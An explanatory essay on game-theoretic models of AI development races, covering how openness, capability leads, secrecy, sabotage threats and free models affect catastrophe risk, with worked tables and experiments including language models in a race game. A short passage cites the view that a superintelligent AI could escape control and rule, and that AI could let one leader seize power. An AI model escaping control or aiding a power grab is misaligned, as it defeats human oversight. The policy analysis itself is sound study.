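Each team's capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. If μ is 5, teams usually differ by more than the single point that any of them could gain by dropping all precautions, so skill mostly decides who wins. If μ is 0.2, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by giving up a little over a fifth of its safety. The race also depends on enmity, *e*, which is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't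 care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a lab can know its budget to the dollar and still not know how hard AI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so there is a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find it, imagine that one team considers cutting its safety by 0.01:

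- Its chance of winning goes up by 0.01/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the cut gains it 0.01 × *se*/μ.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it 0.01/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n* and *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

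The number of teams matters because a team's own carelessness can harm it only if it wins, which happens less often in a bigger field. Yet carelessness raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete. With μ and *e* both at 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues then consider teams that each know their own capability *x* but nobody else's. Each team chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. With two teams at full enmity, this is half of *x*, so a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weaker team chooses less safety because it has little hope of winning except by being careless. Averaged over all possible winners, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)),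 as long as μ is below *en* − *e* + 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and it chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it. That level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's capability lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the runner-up could have won with a safety level of nearly 0.4 and would have preferred that to the 0.3 it got from losing.

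The chance of disaster in this case is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is no larger than *e*. When μ is larger, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the formula gains the term (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*).

| Chance of disaster when μ = 1 | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
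| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nothing. The bottom row shows why most clearly. Two teams that know nothing choose complete safety, because a small cut would probably not change who wins. The gap between them is below 0.5 in three races out of four, and when they can see it, the leader in those races has to cut its safety to stay in front. The fourth race can't offset those cuts, because safety can't go above 1.

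In that row, the outcome is even worse when each team knows only its own capability. Even the strongest possible team then chooses a safety level of just 0.67, because its rival could be right behind it. A team that can see it has a wide lead can slow down and take more precautions.

### What spreading research does to the race

Spreading research changes several of these quantities. It adds teams, because newcomers can start from published work. It lowers μ, because teams that read the same papers differ less in what they can do. It reveals how capable each team is. It may also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to do that, along with joint projects and common aims.

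Their paper gives no figures for openness, so the table applies the paper's formula for teams that know every team's capabilities to an imagined case. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| | Teams | Enmity | μ | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile labs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Three newcomers join | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Enmity halves | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Differences in capability halve | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

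Halving enmity almost exactly cancels the effect of three newcomers, and then levelling capabilities brings the danger back up. That rise isn't specific to the numbers chosen, because for a given number of teams the formula depends only on μ divided by *e*. Research that makes teams twice as alike in capability must therefore also halve their enmity to keep the danger the same. If neither lab had known any capability at the start, even its own, the top row would be 0.50 and openness would look worse.

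So in this model the case for openness depends on enmity falling a long way, and it's hard to say whether it would. Reading a rival's papers might build some trust, but it doesn't obviously make losing to that rival more bearable, whereas a share of the rival's winnings would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the firms value those causes as much as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity. For two teams that started at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 0.67 to 0.42. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the same pledge lowers enmity only to 0.625.

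Sharing profits in this way doesn't add teams to the race or make the existing teams more evenly matched. It is close to what Ilya Sutskever had in mind when he said that OpenAI would share the fruits of AI but not the science. However, the winner might not pay, since a firm that has won this race might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts meant to enforce its promise.

Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With two teams, there is danger only if both have a capability below 1.5, which happens 9% of the time. With five, all must be below 3, which happens about 8% of the time, but the winner is then usually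 nearer the top of that range, where teams take less risk.

This does not support openness, because openness tends to remove both conditions. When all teams can see one another's capabilities, the danger at the same settings rises from about 10% with two teams to 22% with five. Shared research also lowers μ towards the range where extra teams increase the danger whatever the teams know.

### Unequal stakes and the number of rivals

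The model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, but real developers differ. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind by setting fire to the oceans, but not all of his colleagues were as worried. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses this example to introduce a model in which some players want to win more than others. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but everyone dies if any player loosens them too far.

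In this model, the danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A more careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. If this is right, the average attitude of the developers who receive shared research matters much less than the attitude of the one most eager to win, and wider sharing is likely to reach a more eager one.

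Polborn also finds, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues, that the danger is greatest with two rivals and falls as more join. If players value winning a tenth as much as survival and a stronger system gives a moderate advantage, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% with two players and 4% with five. If a small edge is nearly decisive, the chance is 42% with two and 32% with five. With more rivals, a slightly stronger system is less likely to win, but dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for each player.

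These figures are for the best equilibrium, and another equilibrium always exists in which everyone drops all restrictions. They also assume that the players are not very hostile. A prize worth a tenth of survival corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.09 in the earlier model, and the proof that more players help covers enmities up to 0.5. Bitter rivals could still behave as Armstrong and colleagues describe.

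*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more worrying result than Polborn's 2025 model. It studies firms that split limited resources between speed and safety in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Loosening restrictions took no resources in the 2025 model, but here every researcher or chip assigned to speed is unavailable for safety. When a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

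There is also a critical number of firms, above which they race even though they expect the winner to end up worse off. Below it, each firm expects to gain from building AGI. Suppose that winning is worth 100 if all goes well, everyone loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The winner expects 40 − 60, or −20. A firm that stands aside while a rival wins expects −60, so it is better off racing. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. It would explain executives who warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also means that their calls for regulation needn't be insincere, since a rule that binds every developer at once would relieve each firm of the pressure from the others.

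Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes catastrophe less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, and more likely when there are more. Published research is somewhat like extra resources, since a firm that reads a result doesn't have to pay to discover it. If the comparison holds, a few firms that share research with one another could become safer, while publishing the same papers openly would also bring in new firms and might push the field past the critical number. This is only an inference from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, since they do not model publication. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a separate model to divide the causes of racing into impatience, the danger to others that a developer ignores, and the contest between labs, and calculates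 the size of each.

### Races that unfold over time

In the models discussed so far, developers choose once and cannot revise their choice, whereas real labs watch one another for years and can change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and infer from it that when the risk is high enough, developers face a coordination problem in which each wants to stop if the other does. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer would gain by continuing even if the other stopped.

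A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If both firms' profits grow by 20% a year when they race at full speed and by 10% when they keep to the safe pace, racing leaves both firms better off unless it brings a chance of disaster above about 10% a year. At low levels of danger, the only equilibrium is to race. At middling levels, the firms may race or keep to the safe pace, and at high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

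This is reassuring about extreme danger, but firms could still race at a wide range of lower risks. They count only their own lost profits, so in this example they would race despite a 5% yearly chance of a disaster that also killed everyone else. The model also leads to the opposite conclusion about information, because firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if they can hide what they have built.

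Han and various colleagues take a different approach, from evolutionary game theory. Developers in their models don't calculate an equilibrium. They copy whichever competitors are doing well, and careful or careless habits spread through the population as a result. In the version by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, a careless developer works *v* times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability *p*. When the prize is close and large, two calculations describe what happens:

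1. If everyone is careful, they split the prize. If everyone is careless, they split it *v* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Care is better for all of them when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*.
2. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, which adds up to 0.5. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, *v* times as fast, which adds up to 1.5*v*(1 − *p*). Care spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

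If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, carelessness spreads even though all developers would be better off if everyone were careful. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a bigger group is more likely to contain at least one careless team, and that team wins. On this point, the result matches that of Armstrong and colleagues, but the evolutionary approach gives a different result for races with a distant finish. When the prize is a million rounds away instead of a hundred, steady earnings along the way matter more, and careful habits do much better.

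Han and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold the innovation zone and suggest that regulators leave it alone. That advice is sensible when the risk is bankruptcy but would be terrible if the risk were extinction. The model measures welfare by the developers' own earnings, so a 30% chance of catastrophe would fall in the innovation zone.

It may also matter who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model the same race on different networks. When each developer competes with four or eight neighbours, carelessness spreads about as much as when everyone competes with everyone. It spreads much less when a few developers have many connections and most have few. A few prominent labs with good habits might therefore make the others more careful, provided that openness doesn't even out the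 field so much that no lab is prominent. But the links in these networks represent competition and imitation, not reading one another's papers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants, paired as rival companies, raced for money. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved their company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe rounds raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

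Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for risk in a separate test didn't predict what they did. Unsafe choices were instead linked to the rival's behaviour. For players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker.

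These patterns fit the racing explanation, but the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, and every group had a rival, so it is hard to separate competitive pressure from a liking for quick money. Language models seem to follow the theory even less closely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares a Qwen model's choices with an evolutionary forecast of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% unsafe play at the three levels of risk. Qwen never played unsafe at any level when the task was described as a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when the same payoffs were described differently.

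### When safety costs no speed

Making AI safer often doesn't make it slower to develop or less powerful, though every model above assumes that it does. A chatbot that ignores instructions, for example, is both unsafe and a bad product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), point out that companies in most industries make their products safe because customers, courts and regulators punish them if they don't. They add that coming first may not be worth much, because a late entrant can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes, and because the race may have no end, so that companies only try to stay ahead.

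Askell and colleagues still expect these incentives for safety to be weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues compare this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that could have endangered pedestrians as well as drivers.

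A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Suppose that customers insist on some safety, so that the first 0.3 doesn't slow a team down, and anything beyond that slows it as much as before. Suppose also that the teams are at full enmity and know nobody's capability, with μ at 1. In a race between five teams, each would have chosen a safety of 0.2, so they now go up to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls from 0.80 to 0.70. In a race between two, each would already have chosen 0.5. The chance of disaster doesn't change, because they gain nothing by going lower and would still lose as much speed as before by going higher.

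## Whether a clear leader or a close race is more dangerous

In the racing models, a developer that can see it is well ahead takes more precautions, because they are less likely to make it lose the race. A clear leader therefore seems safer than a close race, which openness tends to produce. But the models leave out what else a leader might do with its advantage, and what its rivals might do to stop it.

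### Time to finish the safety work

Bostrom gives the simplest argument for a clear lead. Suppose that once an AI is otherwise finished, its developer needs another six months to develop and test a way of controlling it. A developer with an eight-month lead can do this work and still release its system two months before anyone else. A developer with a two-month lead would end up four months behind any rival that skips the work, so its caution may only put a more careless developer ahead.

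The argument depends on the safety work having to come last. If researchers could finish a control method in advance, every developer could install it from the start and nobody would need a lead. Bostrom worries that part of the method may depend on the details of the particular AI system, so that nobody can invent or install that part until the system is highly developed.

Safeguards may also make an AI perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Few developers facing close competition could sell such a system. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept the slowdown until researchers found safeguards that reduced speed less. It could also use the time to negotiate a worldwide agreement against launching faster but less safe systems.

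Sharing research shrinks the lead that makes all this possible. It also adds competitors, and Bostrom expects that with enough of them, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of ten close rivals independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 65%.

Nobody knows how long the last stage of safety work will take. If it takes a week, even close competitors can probably do it, but if it takes three years, a six-month lead won't be enough. The case for a lead is strongest if the work takes longer than close competitors can spare but can be finished within the lead.

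### Whether the leader would use the time

A lead gives a developer room to slow down, but it may still choose to race. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment. In their model, a leader that has reached the limit of what safety research can handle may slow down while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on, but if it keeps racing, the leader is safe only briefly and loses its lead. In one of their examples, slowing down against a rival that keeps racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing on is worth 0.3448. A firm that cares only about profit will therefore race, even though the difference is only 1.5%.

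A leader that has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle keeps racing even if its rival would cooperate, because by waiting it would give up too much growth and still face the danger in the meantime. So a lead seems most useful to a developer that slows down early and trusts its rival not to rush ahead of it.

The danger also depends on how the laggard feels about losing. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap makes a race safer if enmity is low and more dangerous if enmity is high. This is probably because a laggard that can accept losing gives up, whereas one that sees defeat as a catastrophe takes desperate risks.

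Those risks matter more if a laggard's own experiments can cause a disaster. In the basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters. They also consider races in which both sides run dangerous tests, and find that each side takes fewer precautions because it bears the full burden of its own care but gets only part of the protection. Each side chooses half as much safety as in the basic model when enmity is at its maximum, neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, and both contribute equally to the danger. A careful leader is therefore much less reassuring in this kind of race.

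### Leads large enough to abuse

The months that a careful leader could spend on safety might also be enough for an ambitious one to dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI can speed up AI research, the leader may be able to make its lead permanent. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems quickly build better ones, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In that time the leader's systems might go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and might then produce cyberweapons that could completely disable a rival's means of retaliation.

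Others doubt that a lead would bring so much power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon, who argues that rivals could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Some analysts also expect spies to steal the leader's advances before it can exploit them. If these doubts are right, a leader could have enough time to make its AI safe but not enough power to conquer anyone. That possibility is the best argument for having a leader. But if Aschenbrenner is right, any lead long enough for serious safety work is probably also long enough for conquest.

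A leader could also turn its AI against its own country. Anyone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did the same work might obey whoever controlled them, so a president or lab head with sole access to the best systems would need far fewer accomplices. Developers of equal strength would be an obstacle to such a plan, which is a point in favour of spreading the technology. But inspectors who know what the systems can do, or a rule that several people must approve sensitive uses, could also obstruct it, and neither requires a developer to give up its lead.

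Rendall and colleagues add that a leader might not stay in charge for long. A state with a decisive lead could become the first to rule the world, but if its superintelligent AI escaped control, the AI would rule instead.

### Why a changing lead can bring on an attack

Rivals may not wait to learn what the leader intends, because a country growing stronger can't reliably promise to be generous later. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war.

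Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 now and 1,000 in the future. A war now would destroy 20% of both amounts and leave the winner with 880. The laggard in AI has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but that will fall to 10% as the leader's AI improves.

- If the laggard fights now, it has an even chance of getting 880, which is worth 440.
- If it keeps the peace, the most it can get at present is the whole 100.
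- In the future, the leader could expect 90% of 800 from a war, or 720, so it will not accept less than that in a settlement. At most 280 is left for the laggard.
- Peace is therefore worth at most 380 to the laggard, so it attacks.

This leaves both countries worse off. If the leader could bind itself to give the laggard 500 in all, it would keep 600 instead of the 440 it expects from the war. But once it is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise, and nobody can force it to.

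| Laggard's chance of winning later | Most that peace can give it | Value of fighting now | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 620 | 440 | Yes |
| 20% | 460 | 440 | Barely |
| 10% | 380 | 440 | No |

Peace becomes possible once the laggard expects to keep at least a 17.5% chance. The expected widening of the gap breaks the peace, not inequality alone. A laggard with a 10% chance both now and later would expect only 88 from fighting, and any deal worth between 88 and 308 to it would suit both sides.

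A gap that is about to close can also be dangerous. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning now and expects an even chance once its rival catches up. Fighting now is worth 792 to the leader, while peace can give it at most 700 (100 now and 600 later), so it has a reason to attack before the gap closes. A sudden release of research after years of secrecy may create this danger, even though people usually expect openness to calm things down by bringing rivals level. A developer that publishes its own research has presumably accepted losing its lead, but someone else's release could erase the lead of a country that has not accepted this. Sharing that keeps countries close from the start avoids the problem.

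How much a war would destroy also matters. If war destroyed half of everything instead of a fifth, the laggard in the original example would get 275 from fighting and could get up to 650 from peace. Nuclear weapons make war at least that destructive, so a preventive attack on a nuclear power looks unattractive unless the laggard expects to lose its own nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. They point out that even unfounded fears of this kind might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

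### Threatening sabotage instead of war

A laggard might do better by sabotaging the leader than by going to war. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) outlines how the United States and China might sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. In the example above, suppose that sabotage would lower the laggard's payoff by 30 but keep its later chance of winning at 40% instead of 10%. The laggard could then get up to 590, compared with 440 from war and 380 from waiting. A leader that expected this would gain little by sprinting ahead, and might prefer to agree on a slower pace and keep its data centres.

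That calculation is too favorable to the proposal. It assumes that the leader doesn't respond to sabotage by starting the war both sides wanted to avoid, and that the damage lasts, although a leader could spread its computers over many sites and would still have its research. Most importantly, it assumes that the laggard notices the sprint in time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that systems a developer keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to monitor than those it has released. A laggard that can't see what the leader has may strike too late, or may strike a leader that was doing nothing unusual.

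The threat should therefore work best when a lead grows slowly and openly. It is least reliable when a developer sprints ahead in secret, which is when a laggard would need it most. Openness about research might help a little, because if everyone has the same algorithms, a lead has to come mainly from computing power, and large data centres are easier to detect than new algorithms.

### Experiments on falling behind

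People who trail in a race may also become reckless without attacking anyone. Fernández Domingos and Han studied this in their race between paired participants, run between June 2024 and July 2025. An unsafe move was worth 1.5 steps and a safe one 1.0, so a company one step behind a cautious rival could draw level by making two unsafe moves. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company with the most steps at the end won 100 tokens, and in a tie each won 50.

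Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Against a safe rival they earned 2.4 tokens instead of 1, and against an unsafe rival they earned 2 instead of 0.6. A winner's chance of losing everything at the end was the share of its moves that had been unsafe multiplied by the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

Under these rules, even a tiny lead is very valuable. If both companies play safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 tokens. If one makes a single unsafe move, it wins outright with 110.4 tokens. Even with the maximum risk set at 90%, its chance of losing them is only 10%, so the move raises its expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Nine unsafe moves against the same rival would cut its expected earnings to about 12. A company facing a careful rival therefore does best by being very slightly less careful, and the rival has the same incentive.

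The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Participants chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. Chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 5% of the time, or 11% if the analysis doesn't account for each player's first-round move. Among players who had just played unsafe while their opponent played safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of an unsafe choice.

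The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, is stronger than the evidence from its exploratory analysis. The game's rules could also explain the result more simply. Only a winner could suffer the setback, and a loser kept all its earnings from the rounds. A player who was hopelessly behind therefore risked nothing by making unsafe moves, so making them was the sensible choice. In a race where one company's accident harms everyone, a company that is far behind has no such protection.

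*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, compared people with seven language models in the two-player race, recording 60 sequences of moves from each model. Over the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The paper also tested two of the models in races with three to five players and sorted their choices by position.

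| Unsafe choices | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no personality assigned | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, told to act as a risk-taker | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no personality assigned | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

The top row fits the idea that falling behind makes a player reckless, but the middle row shows the opposite pattern. The researchers suspect that players in the middle row got ahead by often making unsafe moves, rather than becoming reckless once ahead. The same effect could have weakened the pattern among people, since human winners made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers. A better experiment would give randomly chosen players a head start.

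The researchers call all these findings exploratory, and the models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, a small Qwen model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison didn't take that test. At most, the two studies make it plausible that trailing encourages risk-taking. They provide little evidence on whether a lab would be safer with a rival one month or one year behind.

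### What rivals know about each other

Developers respond to the gap they believe exists, which may differ from the real one. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this in a race between two states. Their model resembles the one by Armstrong and colleagues, except that luck also affects who wins. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and a quantity called decisiveness determines how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a performance edge of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

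A race is more decisive when the winner depends more on performance and less on luck. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety changes the result more often. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer. Two states compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but they cut safety drastically if they discover they are nearly equal. When luck plays a large part, the first effect is stronger, so states that can see each other's capabilities run a safer race than states that know only their own. When the better performer almost always wins, seeing each other's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

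This suggests that openness about capabilities is safest early on, while researchers are still unsure what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see that a bomb was achievable. The Americans had begun to conceal their results, and later went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

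Emery-Xu and colleagues give other examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned them out "like sausages". The Americans rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Accurate information might have prevented that rush, but it prompted one in the case of Sputnik. The American satellite programme was only four months behind, and it proceeded without much urgency until the Soviet launch in October 1957 made the gap public. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, but they make it hard to believe that more information always helps or always harms.

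False beliefs about a rival's progress have been especially harmful in the past. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The same paper says that Western observers have overestimated China's progress in AI before, and recommends that any national AI project spend heavily on measuring rivals' actual progress, for example by tracking how much electricity data centres use. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

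AI is harder to count than missiles, and labs use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh work out how this delay before release affects two firms that are both keeping to a safe pace. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and each firm's models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly speeds up to full speed gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing, but it can't undo the lead.

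The table applies their formula to an invented case. A firm's full-speed progress raises its own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and both firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safe pace | Longest delay at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | None |
| 11% | About 6 months |
| 12% | About 13 months |
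| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm when racing is only slightly too risky to be worthwhile. At much higher risks, each firm would hold back anyway because of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the lab. A firm can tell rivals how capable its system is without explaining how to build it. Governments that want to look inside a secret project without permission have to rely on methods such as spies, leaks, whistleblowers and hacking.

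A lab that warns others about a danger can reveal that it is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own AI and can publish proof of it. Defenders can then protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the lab has made a breakthrough and speed up. Suppose that 60% of labs with such a finding are well advanced, and that the competitor speeds up only if it thinks the lab is at least 50% likely to be one of them. Suppose also that the lab gains 2 from warning, minus anything from 0 to 5 for preparing the report. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1.

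If the competitor sped up after every warning, no advanced lab would publish one, so the competitor would have no reason to speed up after a warning. In equilibrium, advanced labs publish 20% of their findings, other labs publish 30%, and the competitor speeds up after half of the warnings. If a government raises the value of warning from 2 to 2.5, labs publish a quarter more warnings, but the competitor speeds up after 62.5% of them.

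Some evidence suggests that labs react to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity programme shortly afterwards, but the public record doesn't establish whether the announcement changed its plans.

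In Ding's model, if a lab's only reason to warn of danger is that it too would suffer in an accident, it publishes a warning only when the extra protection outweighs the risk from a faster rival. Its warnings therefore make an accident less likely overall, so the model doesn't imply that labs should keep quiet about danger. With an outside reward for publishing, this is no longer assured, because the lab may publish a warning that adds more risk by speeding up its rival than it prevents.

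## What freely available models do to the profit from racing

Most AI developers race at least partly for money, and a company can't charge much for a model if its customers can download one that is nearly as good for free. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor concluded from this in 2024 that open models probably don't add to racing and may even reduce it.

### The price of being ahead

In Taylor's model, one company sells a closed model, while anyone can use the best open-weight model for free. The free model is worth f(x) per day to a customer and the closed model is worth f(y), where x and y are what their developers spent on training. The customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) per day for the closed model, so a better free model lowers the company's revenue.

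Racing depends instead on what the company would gain by training a better model at a cost of z. Its daily revenue per customer would rise from f(y) − f(x) to f(z) − f(x), a gain of f(z) − f(y). The free model's value, f(x), cancels out, so improving the free model lowers the company's revenue but not its gain from upgrading.

The exception is a free model that is about to overtake the one the company sells. Suppose the free model is worth 4 a day to a customer, the company's closed model 6 and its upgrade 9. The table gives revenue per customer over 300 days, before training costs, if the free model improves after day 100.

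| Free model's value after day 100 | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with it | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | 600 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,300 | 900 |
| 7 | 200 | 900 | 700 |
| 9 | 200 | 500 | 300 |

If the upgrade costs 800 per customer to train, the company trains it when the free model stays at 4 or reaches 5, but not when it reaches 7 or 9. A newcomer with no existing product would earn the amounts in the third column by training the same model, and those amounts fall with every improvement in the free model. Free models should therefore discourage newcomers more reliably than they discourage established companies.

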